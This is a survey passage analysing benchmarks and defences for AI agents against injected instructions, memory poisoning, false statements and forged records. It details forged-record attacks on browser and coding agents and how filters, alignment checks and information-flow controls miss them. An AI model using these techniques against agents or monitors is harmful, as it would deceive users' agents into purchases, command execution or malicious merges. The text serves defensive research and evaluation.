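*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on both indirect injection and memory poisoning. The agents work in ten roles, such as managing computer systems or an online shop, and the attacker has added tools to their toolkits. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool. In the injection attack, the output of an ordinary tool contains an instruction to use the attacker's tool. In the memory attack, the attacker adds plans that include the malicious tool to the agent's memory, which stores earlier requests with plans for carrying them out. The agent may retrieve one of the attacker's plans as an example and copy it.

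Injection succeeded 27.55% of the time on average and memory poisoning 7.92%. Across the 13 models, the published rates for the two attacks have a rank correlation of 0.32. That figure is fragile, since it rises to 0.63 without Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest injection rate (6.4%) and the highest memory poisoning rate (25.65%). Llama 3 70B had the reverse pattern, with a high injection rate (43.7%) and the lowest memory poisoning rate (1.85%).

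Some of the low rates probably come from a lack of ability. Llama 3.1 8B completed 0.75% of its ordinary tasks and Mixtral 8x7B completed none, so they may have failed to follow the attacker's instructions for the same reason they failed to follow the user's. Li and colleagues call this "security by incompetence".

Even a reliable correlation between resistance to the two attacks would be weak evidence about false beliefs, because the benchmark mainly compares two channels for changing what an agent does. The poisoned memories are plans for the agent to copy, not false facts, and both attacks push it towards the same forbidden tool.

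### Attacks that only describe a tool

Some attacks in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to plain false statements. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents find and call tools from many providers. In MSB, the attacker runs a malicious provider. MSB has 2,000 attack cases of 12 types. Ordinary code checks the agent's workspace for the intended damage, such as altered data.

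GPT-5 obeyed commands in a tool's response in only 0.33% of cases when the response posed as a message from the user, and in 1.31% when it posed as an error message with instructions for fixing the problem. But it did much worse against tools that only made claims. In one attack, a tool describes itself as the best in the world and asks for information it doesn't need. GPT-5 called that tool and supplied the information in 86.25% of cases, although the genuine tool was also available. In another attack, a tool falsely reports that a different tool has replaced it, and the replacement asks for the information. This worked in 75% of cases.

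Zhang, Li and colleagues also combined the boastful description with a command that posed as the user's, and GPT-5 never carried out that command. The same description therefore led to very different results depending on what GPT-5 had to do next for the attack to succeed. The harms differ, though, so this isn't a clean comparison of claims with commands. Ending a running process seems harmful, but giving a tool a needless detail, such as the model's name, may not. GPT-5 also gave away the information in 98.75% of cases without any boast or false report, so the claims mattered only for getting it to call the tool. It also followed 48.85% of the commands placed in a tool's description, so it didn't resist commands in general.

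### Why separate benchmarks can't fill the gap

A May 2026 analysis by Li and colleagues suggests that comparing a model's score on an injection benchmark with its score on a separate benchmark for false content would be unreliable. They ran twelve models on four agent safety benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests from their users, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test injected instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. Agreement between the four rankings of the models, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10, about what random rankings would produce.

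Two benchmarks that test the same weakness can disagree. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for 100% of the attacks on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Ten of the twelve models fell for none of the InjecAgent attacks, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. None of the four benchmarks tests false content, so these results don't show that resistance to commands and resistance to false content are separate.

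The rates of 100% are hard to reconcile with other studies, in which AgentDojo's standard attack seldom worked on recent models. Li and colleagues consider the rates genuine, but a reversed scale would produce the same pattern. Correcting such a reversal would move Grok 4.20 from least to most vulnerable on AgentDojo, which is also its position on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. The AgentDojo ranking would then agree with the ODCV-Bench ranking rather than oppose it. The low W is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves.

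Results are hard to compare beyond these four tests too. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found no universally comparable measure except attack success rate, and what counts as a success varies widely.

| Benchmark | What counts as a successful attack | Attacks without any command? | More than one session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch | The final answer shows the intended harm | Yes, including misinformation | No |
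| Agent Security Bench | The agent uses the attacker's tool | Only poisoned plans | No, the memory is already poisoned |
| MCP Security Bench | The workspace shows the intended damage | Some, about which tool to use | No |
| AgentDojo | The simulated environment shows the attacker's aim | No | No |
| InjecAgent | The agent follows the attacker's instruction | No | No |
| INFUSE | A judge finds that the planted text influenced the agent, or code finds traces | A few, such as false error reports | No |
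| MPBench | The planted text enters memory, then affects a later response | Yes, false facts and false records | Yes, two |
| MemoryDojo | The agent does what the attacker wanted in a later task | Some, worded as user preferences | Yes, many |

### How a successful lie can score as a failed attack

In the supplier example, the false recall notice makes the purchasing agent order from B instead of A. Both are approved suppliers, and the agent orders with the tool it is supposed to use. A benchmark that counts only forbidden tool calls would record the attack as failed, because the agent never used the attacker's tool, leaked a password or paid a stranger.

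The utility score might not reveal the problem either. Agent Security Bench and MCP Security Bench both count a user's task as complete if the agent called the tools the task requires. The deceived agent called all of them, so it would get full marks for both security and utility.

Commands can also produce ordinary-looking actions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes attacks that add, remove or reorder an agent's actions from attacks that change only the content of those actions, such as the recipient or amount of a payment. Results for one kind of target may not apply to another. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. Standard attacks with fixed targets succeeded 3.2% of the time, but attacks that asked for an incorrect result related to the user's own task succeeded 36.7% of the time.

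A benchmark's tasks can also fail to reveal a weakness to false statements. If the user specifies the payee and the amount, a false statement on a web page can't change either. *AutoDojo* divides requests into those that specify everything, those that leave details such as an amount to the retrieved content, and those that leave even the choice of action to that content. Injections succeeded far more often against the last group. False statements should also have more influence there, though *AutoDojo* did not test them. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of tasks in which the agent has to rely on what it reads.

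Conversely, benchmarks that score only answers don't detect when an agent answers correctly but also sends the user's files to an attacker.

### The nearest existing comparisons

Researchers can score lies by the actions they cause if they specify the harmful action in advance. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 196 false notices about payments, passwords, schedules and similar matters with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. The agent reads a notice, and its user asks it to act on the notice. Four older or smaller models made the harmful tool call in 91% to 99% of cases, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 48%. When the models first had to rate the notice's credibility, these rates fell by 15 percentage points on average. Even then, models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

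A harmful action after a false notice therefore doesn't prove that the agent believed the notice, since the agent may have doubted it and done what its user asked anyway. The notices also mix claims with requests to the reader. When Kanaan and colleagues removed the direct requests, the agents took fewer harmful actions and fewer legitimate ones. The study has no matching set of injected commands, so on its own it can't show whether agents that resist false notices also resist commands.

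*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares commands and claims more directly, but in only three of its 120 attack cases. Those three use web pages that look alike and reach the agent in the same way, and they differ mainly in whether the planted text gives commands or states something as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the commands against other sources and detected the attack, but it accepted the claim and put the attacker's value in the document it was writing. Wei and colleagues conclude that claims bypass all of the model's defences, but three cases on one model are too few to show that.

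Commands can also work better than statements. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested 20 versions of a planted text meant to enter an agent's long-term memory. With GPT-5.4, an explicit request to save the information succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 8.3% for indirect wording. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 24.2% and zero.

The two results are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much the attacker needs to change the agent's behavior. Sonnet 4.6 was already writing a document and needed a value to put in it, so supplying a false one was enough. An agent reading a page may have no reason to save anything from it until somebody asks. A test that uses a different harmful action for each attack can't separate this effect from a difference in the agent's resistance to the two attacks.

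### A paired test

A better experiment would keep the harmful action the same and change only how the attacker tries to bring it about. For example, the purchasing agent could read a trade website before choosing between A and B, and have access to an official register of recalls. The attacker wants the order to go to B. The researchers would run the same request with four versions of the website:

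| Planted text | Correct order | What a wrong order measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | The agent's ordinary errors |
| Command to order from B | A | Weakness to commands |
| False recall notice about A | A, because the register shows no recall | Weakness to false claims |
| True recall notice about A | B, because the register confirms it | Failure to use outside information |

If the agent orders from B in 5% of runs without planted text, 10% with the command and 65% with the false notice, the command has raised the rate by 5 percentage points and the false notice has raised it by 60. The true notice is necessary because an agent that ignored every website would resist both attacks and still be a poor buyer. Results with the true notice would also help identify models that seem secure only because they can't do the job.

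The two attacks need the same position on the page, a similar length and tone, and equal effort from their writers. Otherwise the test might only compare a badly written command with a well-written false claim. One way to equalise the effort is to have the same model rewrite both texts for the same number of rounds, using feedback from trial runs. Researchers should ask the agent how credible it finds the notice only in separate runs, because Kanaan and colleagues found that asking changes what the agent does.

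Researchers would need many such scenarios and more than 15 models, preferably from different developers, to learn whether models with one weakness tend to have the other. A developer who wants to know whether a particular defence against one attack also helps against the other could learn a lot from a single model by running all four versions before and after adding the defence.

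## Do defences against injected instructions stop forged records?

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues ran two kinds of attack on the same agent, with and without a range of added defences. They tested injected commands and forged records, which are pieces of text that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as the sender of an email or the result of an earlier tool call. They call the use of forged records agent data injection.

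A forged record gives the agent false beliefs about who wrote something or what has already happened, but leaves its user's task unchanged. This differs from a plain false statement. If a web page falsely reports a recall of supplier A's parts, the claim appears as the page's own, whereas a forged record would make the same claim seem to come from the official register.

### The formal definition of a forged record

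Choi and colleagues define agent data injection in the same notation as instruction injection, with I for the instructions, D_T for trusted data, D_U for data that strangers can write, and D_A for the attacker's text. It succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)).

This equation differs from the one for instruction injection only on the right side, which was LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U)) there. The attacker's text is now attached to the trusted data instead of the instructions, so the model responds almost as if a trusted tool had produced it.

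Suppose a salesperson at supplier B emails the purchasing agent. In instruction injection, the email orders the agent to buy from B, and the agent obeys as it would obey its user. In agent data injection, the body of the email contains what looks like a separate message from the company's own quality manager, reporting faults in supplier A's parts. The agent believes the message is real, but it is still looking for the most reliable supplier.

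"Trusted" here means only that the tool or service generated the data, such as the sender field of an email, and the sender may still be lying.

The difference between the two equations suggests why a defence might stop only one of the attacks. A perfect barrier between I and the rest of the context would prevent instruction injection, but it would not separate D_T from D_U, which usually reach the model in the same block of text.

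### Why a strict parser would not be fooled

Tools use punctuation to show the model where one piece of data ends and the next begins. In JSON, a common data format, quotation marks enclose each piece of text and braces enclose each record. Ordinary programs read JSON with a parser, which applies fixed rules. If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the mail tool puts a backslash before it so the parser treats the mark as part of the body. The parser therefore finds one email with one sender, whatever the sender writes.

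A language model infers structure from patterns in the text instead of applying such rules, so it can treat an email body laid out like the end of one email and the start of another as two emails, despite the backslashes. A rough imitation can therefore be enough, whereas an SQL injection needs the exact characters that the database's parser recognises.

Choi and colleagues tested this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 157 test cases involving calendars, files, emails, code discussions, paper reviews and web pages. They asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were, and counted an attack as successful if the model returned the attacker's data. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON, depending on the model, and 33.3% to 100% on web pages. The web agents' tools don't mark imitated formatting as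 ordinary text, so attackers can copy the real format exactly.

The choice of characters made little difference on JSON. With GPT-5.2, the success rate stayed between 35.8% and 43.3% when the attacker used curly quotation marks, parentheses or dollar signs. The choice mattered more on web pages, where inexact imitations reduced the rate from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%. Complete forged JSON records were also far more effective than stray fields that didn't form a valid record, which succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. The models apparently respond to the overall shape of a record more than to any one punctuation mark.

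Dabirsiaghi's forged approvals, which imitated the label in front of a user's message, exploited the same weakness in the conversation itself.

### Three attacks on real products

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated forged records on products that people use. In the first demonstration, a user asks a web agent to summarise a product's reviews. Such agents usually give the model a numbered list of the page's elements. To click an element, the model outputs its number, and ordinary software finds the matching button. The attacker posts a review containing text that looks like another entry in this list. The fake entry describes a button for reading more but carries the number of the real purchase button. When the model tries to read the rest of the review, the software places an order. This worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser.

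Another attack targets a developer who asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. The attacker posts a comment that includes a fake second comment, apparently from a maintainer, recommending a command. The agent then runs that command on the developer's computer.

In the last attack, the attacker forges part of the agent's own history. A user asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. In the change's description, the attacker writes a fake tool call and a fake result that shows harmless code. The agent concludes that it has already fetched the code, approves the harmless version, and merges the real, malicious change without reading it. This attack and the forged maintainer's comment both worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

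In all three cases, the agent did what its user asked, and the user would have approved of its actions if the forged record had been genuine. The forged maintainer comment comes closest to instruction injection because the agent runs a command that the attacker wrote, but it does so because the user told it to follow the maintainer. When a comment plainly came from an unknown user, the agents generally refused to run the command. A false belief about who wrote a comment can therefore give an attacker the same power as an injected instruction.

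Asking the user for approval did not prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't show which element it was about to click. The coding agents showed the command but explained it using the forged record, for example by saying that the maintainer had suggested installing a certain package. A user who relied on that explanation would share the agent's false belief. A developer could catch the forged review by checking the code separately, but then the agent would have saved them little work.

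### The same defences against both attacks

For the main comparison, Choi and colleagues used AgentDojo with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. They ran the benchmark's 935 instruction attacks and added 108 forged-record attacks, 55 of them in the office workspace. They also changed the tool results from YAML to JSON, which they consider more common in real tools.

Instruction attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases without an added defence and in at most 0.7% with any of the defences. The table shows the results for forged records, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

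| Added defence | What it does | Successful attacks, out of 108 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 53 | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans outside text for injected commands | 54 | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 49 | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside text | 44 | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds unpredictable characters to the names of fields | 31 | 28.7% |
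| CaMeL without policies | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses tools | 27 | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 25 | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules | 24 | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0 | 0% |

Defences that look for commands or for departures from the user's task made almost no difference. Those that restrict how data can be used, or make its structure harder to imitate, roughly halved the attacks' success rate. The four results between 22.2% and 28.7% differ by only seven attacks, which is too few to rank those defences.

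### Training a model to disregard orders

Even the agent with no added defence had some protection, because developers train models to resist injected instructions, a practice known as model hardening. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In one, called the instruction hierarchy, a model learns from generated examples to give the system's and the user's instructions priority over conflicting ones in a tool's output. In the other, SecAlign, each training example has an input, a desirable response that follows the user, and an undesirable one that follows the injected command. Training makes the desirable response more likely.

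Both methods are designed for attacks in which the injected text is an order. They train the model to use what a tool returns without obeying it, but a forged record works if the model simply uses it as data. The training doesn't teach the model to tell the real sender field from an imitation a few lines below. Choi and colleagues suggest that developers could extend the training to cover this distinction, but they did not test the idea.

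### Scanning the input and checking the actions

Llama Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, is a classifier that scans text for signs of injected commands before the agent reads it. It relies on attacks looking different from ordinary data. It flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks (34.9%) but none of the 108 forged records. At the same rate, it would have flagged about 38 of them. With the filter, 54 attacks succeeded, compared with 53 without it, which is effectively the same result.

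Researchers could also train a classifier to recognise imitated records, but legitimate emails and files can contain text laid out as data too. How such filters handle false statements that don't imitate anything is a separate question.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, uses a second language model to read the agent's context and reason step by step about whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. This assumes that a compromised agent will depart from its task. But an agent that merges code after a forged review appears to approve it is still doing its task, and the second model reads the same forged review.

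AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 forged-record attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those referrals. For the other 13 it gave unrelated reasons, which could lead the reviewer to the wrong decision. Only four fewer attacks succeeded with the check than without it.

### Fixing the plan in advance

In a plan-then-execute system, a planner uses the user's request to choose the steps before the agent reads any outside text, and separate executors carry them out. If the plan is to read the discussion, find the maintainer's fix and apply it, no comment can add a step that emails the user's passwords to a stranger. But the plan is the same whether the maintainer's comment is real or forged, and the executors pass a forged comment's contents on to the later steps.

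IsolateGPT, the system of this kind in the test, reduced the number of successful forged-record attacks from 53 to 44, a difference small enough that some of it may be chance. Choi and colleagues suspect that the executor, which only ran the planned calls and returned results, attended more closely to how the results should be structured. They note that a plan which also fixed the exact arguments of each call would limit what forged records could change, but the agent could then no longer adapt to what it finds. For example, the plan couldn't include the account number from a bill the agent hasn't read yet.

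*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) adds a monitor to a fixed plan. The monitor allows or denies every tool call, and an optional sanitiser removes instructions from outside text before the model reads it. The paper defines an agent as secure if an injection can't reveal anything about the user's data beyond what a reference agent would already leak. This definition covers leaks, but a forged record can do harm without one. If the plan includes a purchase, for example, a forged record could make the agent choose the wrong supplier without revealing any data.

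### Rules for each tool call

Progent blocks tool calls that the user's request doesn't justify. Its rules can restrict which tools the agent may call and what arguments it may give them. For example, a rule might allow payments only to a certain account. Progent would then block a payment to any other account, even if a forged record had deceived the model into making it.

This assumes that whoever writes the rules knows the right values beforehand. If the user names the account, a rule can require it. If the user only asks the agent to pay the bill, the rule has to allow whatever account the bill specifies. Progent prevented forged-record attacks when its rules covered the argument the attacker had corrupted, but 22.2% of the attacks still succeeded. The agent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 86.5% without it.

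Ji and colleagues list loose control over tool parameters and policies that cover too little among the main reasons defences fail against injected instructions. Forged records can get through the same gaps. A short list of permitted tools can block injected commands that call for a tool the task doesn't need, as they often do. But a forged record usually works through a tool the task requires, so only rules about the tool's arguments can stop it. Using a language model to write these rules saves work, but Choi and colleagues know of no practical method that automatically produces detailed, highly accurate rules.

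### Two models and labelled data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the agent's work between two language models. One reads only trusted text and decides which tools to call. The other, the quarantined model, reads outside text but can't call tools. It extracts what the first model needs, such as a sender's name or an amount, and stores it in a variable, which the first model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. An injected command in an email therefore never reaches the model that chooses the tools.

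A forged record can work without reaching that model. If the user asks for a reply to the latest message from Alice, the first model correctly plans to find Alice's message and answer it. The quarantined model then mistakes part of the attacker's email for a message from Alice and stores the wrong text. The tool calls are all ones the user would expect, but some of the data comes from the attacker. When separating the two models was the only defence, 25.0% of the forged-record attacks succeeded.

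The full version of CaMeL also tracks data flow, labelling each value with its source and passing the label on to anything computed from it. A policy can then block a sensitive action, such as a payment to an account number that came from an untrusted source. This should help against forged records, because a forged sender's name in the body of an email is still labelled as coming from that email body, whatever the model believes.

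In the normal setting, however, the success rate was 23.1%, only two attacks fewer than without policies. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the software failed to pass on the untrusted label, so the policies treated the attacker's data as safe. The test therefore doesn't show how well normal tracking would work without the bug.

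CaMeL's strict setting also tracks implicit flows, in which a value affects an action without becoming part of it. For example, a program might approve a purchase if an email came from the manager. The approval contains no text from the email, but it depends on who the sender seems to be. In the strict setting, no forged-record attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 35 of 96 ordinary tasks (36.5%), compared with 83 for the undefended agent.

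An agent that did nothing would also resist every attack, so the strict setting's attack success rate of zero could simply reflect the agent's failure to work. If the setting had caused failures at random, the attack success rate should have fallen roughly in line with utility, from 49.1% to about 21%. The drop to zero suggests that it blocked forged records in particular, although the failures were probably not random, because the policies restrict actions that depend on outside text, and forged records can influence those same actions.

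Some loss of utility is hard to avoid when a model reads trusted and untrusted text together. Its output could depend on any part of that text, so a careful tracker has to treat a genuine sender's address as untrusted if the model extracted it from a block that also contained the email's body. An ordinary parser could avoid this problem by taking the address from the correct field, but many web pages and documents have no such fields. Choi and colleagues also extended CaMeL's policies to detect unsafe data in the agent's final answer, which may have further limited what the agent could do.

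Wang and colleagues found similar drawbacks when they tested eight defences against prompt injection. None combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Defences that monitor or restrict the agent's actions could triple the cost of running it, and some refused complex tasks early on.

### Names that an attacker can't guess

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the click attack because it gives each element on a page a random identifier instead of the next number in a sequence. The attacker has to write the review before the agent opens the page, so they can't know which identifier the purchase button will have.

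Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to JSON. They added six random characters to the end of each field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. If each character is a digit or a lower-case letter, there are about 2.2 billion possible endings. Earlier defences against injected commands used unpredictable markers to separate instructions from data, or text from different sources, while theirs marks the fields within a single tool result.

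In the simple question tests, this reduced the success rate on JSON to between 0% and 3.0%. But the rate stayed just as low when the researchers gave the attacker the correct ending, so secrecy can't be the main reason for the improvement. The added instruction may have made the models more careful about structure in general. Secrecy did matter on web pages, where the defence only replaced the numbers with random identifiers. The success rate fell to zero when the attacker didn't know the identifier, but was between 60% and 100% when the attacker did.

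In the AgentDojo test, randomised field names reduced the attacks' success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%, while utility fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%, a difference of three tasks. In the attacks that still worked, the attacker added a false item to a list that the agent used as a whole. If the user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included the forged transaction, even though its field names had the wrong endings. A program that parsed the list and added up the amounts wouldn't make this mistake, because it would read the forged transaction as part of another transaction's description.

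An alternative is to remove suspicious punctuation from outside text. Many characters can serve as imitation punctuation, so Choi and colleagues had to remove a wide range of them. In the simple tests, this cut the attack success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web pages. But the share of ordinary questions about JSON that the models answered correctly fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need the same characters.

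### What the comparison can't show

With no added defence, only about two of the 935 instruction attacks succeeded, which left almost nothing for the added defences to prevent. The test therefore shows that injected instructions rarely worked on GPT-5.2, but not whether IsolateGPT or Progent stops them. It does give evidence about the input filter, because Choi and colleagues also counted the attacks that the filter detected, which included some commands but no forged records.

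The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% shows that a model can resist one set of instruction attacks almost completely and still be highly vulnerable to forged records. It doesn't show how much more vulnerable the model is to forged records in general, because the two sets of attacks weren't comparable. The instruction attacks came from a public benchmark that model developers have known since 2024, while the forged records were new and written by people who knew the format of the agent's data. In CAISI's tests, attacks written for a particular model succeeded much more often, so better instruction attacks on GPT-5.2 might have narrowed the gap.

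The attacks also had different aims. Some forged records counted as successful if they led to a wrong answer, such as an incorrect total, while most of AgentDojo's instruction attacks are meant to make the agent take an extra action. A wrong total may be easier to cause than an unauthorised payment.

Choi and colleagues fixed all 108 attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to each defence. This strengthens the negative results, since the filter and AlignmentCheck failed even against unadapted attacks, but it makes the partial successes less certain. Ji and colleagues tailored attacks to the weaknesses of particular defences against injected instructions, and raised success rates up to fourfold by exploiting loose control over tools and almost fivefold by exploiting errors in the models that check for attacks. An attacker who knew that a system randomised its field names could concentrate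 on lists and totals.

CaMeL's strict setting should hold up better against such attackers, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Still, even if the 108 attacks were a random sample of all possible ones, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The guarantee also depends on the software working as designed, and the bug in the normal setting shows that it may not. Ji and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw in another defence that was supposed to isolate malicious text.

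Results from other teams support some of these findings. Fei and colleagues' rent notice got past a modified version of Progent, and Dabirsiaghi's forged user labels also succeeded, both without the injected instructions that most filters look for. However, neither study repeats the comparison of defences on AgentDojo.

### Vendors' responses and newer models

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and OpenAI has since released several more capable models. Newer models resist injected instructions much better, but that improvement may not carry over to forged records. Choi's short post *Agent Data Injection* reports that the click attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The post describes a demonstration but gives no success rate, so it doesn't show whether the attack has become harder.

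Choi and colleagues reported all the vulnerabilities to the companies before submitting their paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied. *Agent Data Injection*, an account of the research by the security firm FPT IS, dates the reports to January 2026. It quotes Choi telling The Hacker News, a security news site, in July that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". This doesn't rule out an unannounced or later fix.

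According to FPT IS, the team repeated the click attack that month on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and it succeeded on both. In its run, Opus 4.8 recognised the disguised purchase button and the planted review, and refused to click "OK" in the next window. But the order had already gone through, and that window only confirmed it.

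## Do filters built for injected instructions catch false statements?

In Choi and colleagues' comparison, the filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged about a third of the injected commands and none of the forged records. A plain false statement, such as a wrong account number in an ordinary sentence, probably gives a filter even less to detect than a forged record does, because it contains no command and doesn't have to imitate the format of real data.

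### What an injection filter learns to detect

Many injection filters are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. They learn whatever features separate the two. Known attacks often contain commands to ignore existing instructions, play a different role or send data somewhere, so the classifiers learn to react to that kind of wording.

Li and Liu (2024) showed in *InjecGuard* that filters built for injected instructions can react to single words. They had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks. None of the open classifiers they tested got more than 60% of these right, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of the best classifiers flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, apparently because of the word "ignore".

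To reduce this problem, Li and Liu tested their own classifier on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of an attack. They then added 1,000 harmless texts built around such tokens to the training data. Their classifier appears to be an earlier version of PIGuard, the filter that *AutoDojo* tested. The classifier raises fewer false alarms, but it learned to recognize attacks from 15,666 injected prompts, and a false statement without a command has more in common with the 61,089 harmless texts in its training data.

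Other filters remove commands and let the agent read the rest. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to mark every token that belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI. In one training example, an email asks its human reader to post an application and make a payment, then tells the reader's email assistant to send bank statements to a stranger. The labels mark only the last request. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the best version of this filter reduced attack success from 34.67% to 3.48%. But if the email gave a false account number for the payment, CommandSans would leave the number in place by design.

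The filter in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) is a larger language model that also sees the user's task. It was trained to delete injected instructions and commands unrelated to the task, and to copy the relevant text around them, so it would normally keep a false statement about the task.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model to check whether a text contains an injected prompt. The model can detect malicious intent or a mismatch with the user's task as well as instruction-like wording, so it could in principle also flag a suspicious statement. With GPT-4.1 as the checker, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the attacks on AgentDojo and flagged 0.56% of the harmless tool results.

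### Four filters against poisoned memories

Dash and colleagues tested these four filters on the planted texts in MPBench, their benchmark for memory poisoning, and also retrained or adapted three of the filters for this attack. They class three kinds of text as having explicit signals: commands to remember something, commands that wait for the user's "yes", and repeated claims. The other texts are false facts, false records of past tasks and extra steps in a procedure.

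| Filter | All attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks with explicit signals flagged | Attacks without explicit signals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
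| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

Every filter missed more than half of the texts without explicit signals. The overall rates partly hide this because most of them are consistent with a mix of 60% texts with explicit signals and 40% without. For PromptArmor, for example, 0.6 × 84.44 + 0.4 × 42.50 is about 67.67. An attacker could avoid explicit signals altogether, and then only the rates in the last column would apply.

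Those detection rates mean little without the false positive rates. CommandSans flagged 28.34% of the attacks without explicit signals but 45.00% of the harmless texts, so there is no sign that it recognised these attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks. Both filters may have flagged so many harmless texts partly because some of MPBench's harmless cases call for the agent to save something, and so may contain genuine instructions of the kind these filters remove. PIGuard and PromptArmor seldom flagged harmless texts, so their detection rates of 18.34% and 42.50% do reflect something in the planted texts.

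PromptArmor did much worse on MPBench than on AgentDojo. Dash and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 70B, which is weaker than GPT-4.1. The choice of model matters, since PromptArmor missed 15.74% of AgentDojo's attacks when Shi and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5. A stronger model might therefore catch more of both kinds of attack on MPBench. But the same model checked both kinds, so its weakness alone can't explain why it caught attacks without explicit signals only half as often as attacks with them.

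Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. That is roughly true of the overall detection rates, but PIGuard's rate for texts without explicit signals rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, although it also raised more false alarms. After retraining, CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms and caught more attacks, both with and without explicit signals. PromptArmor was the only filter that did not improve. The retrained filters may have learned what memory poisoning tends to look like, or they may partly have learned the writing patterns of the language model that generated the test cases from templates.

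Explicit signals don't guarantee detection either. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) screened what a health-records agent could save, using keyword rules and a trust score based partly on a language model's judgement. The planted texts told the agent to use another patient's record instead of the right one, often with the false explanation that the data had moved. With GPT-4o-mini, the screen rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with the highest possible trust score, and 54 of them were poisoned. Sunil and colleagues suspect that the explanations made the commands more convincing.

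### A test with 360 false memories

Karunanidhi tested false statements in a purer form, using LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The answer to each question is in a set of about 50 conversations totaling 115,000 tokens. For 120 of the questions, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer, like the false number of Spotify playlists, and wrote three short exchanges between user and assistant that stated it. This produced 360 false memories, about 1.2% of everything stored. The model wrote each set of exchanges in one pass, without feedback from the memory system.

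That system, Aegis, screens each entry before storing it. It checks the length and format, looks for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, and applies rules that match override phrases, role-play and attempts to extract data. A language model then examines entries from untrusted sources. For each question, Aegis retrieves 15 memories, and Claude Sonnet 5 answers using only those.

Karunanidhi also measured how well Aegis and several alternatives detect injected instructions, because a weak screen would have made the test uninformative. The harmless texts in the last column are the 339 sentences from Li and Liu.

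| Screen | Direct injections flagged | Indirect injections flagged | Harmless texts with trigger words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
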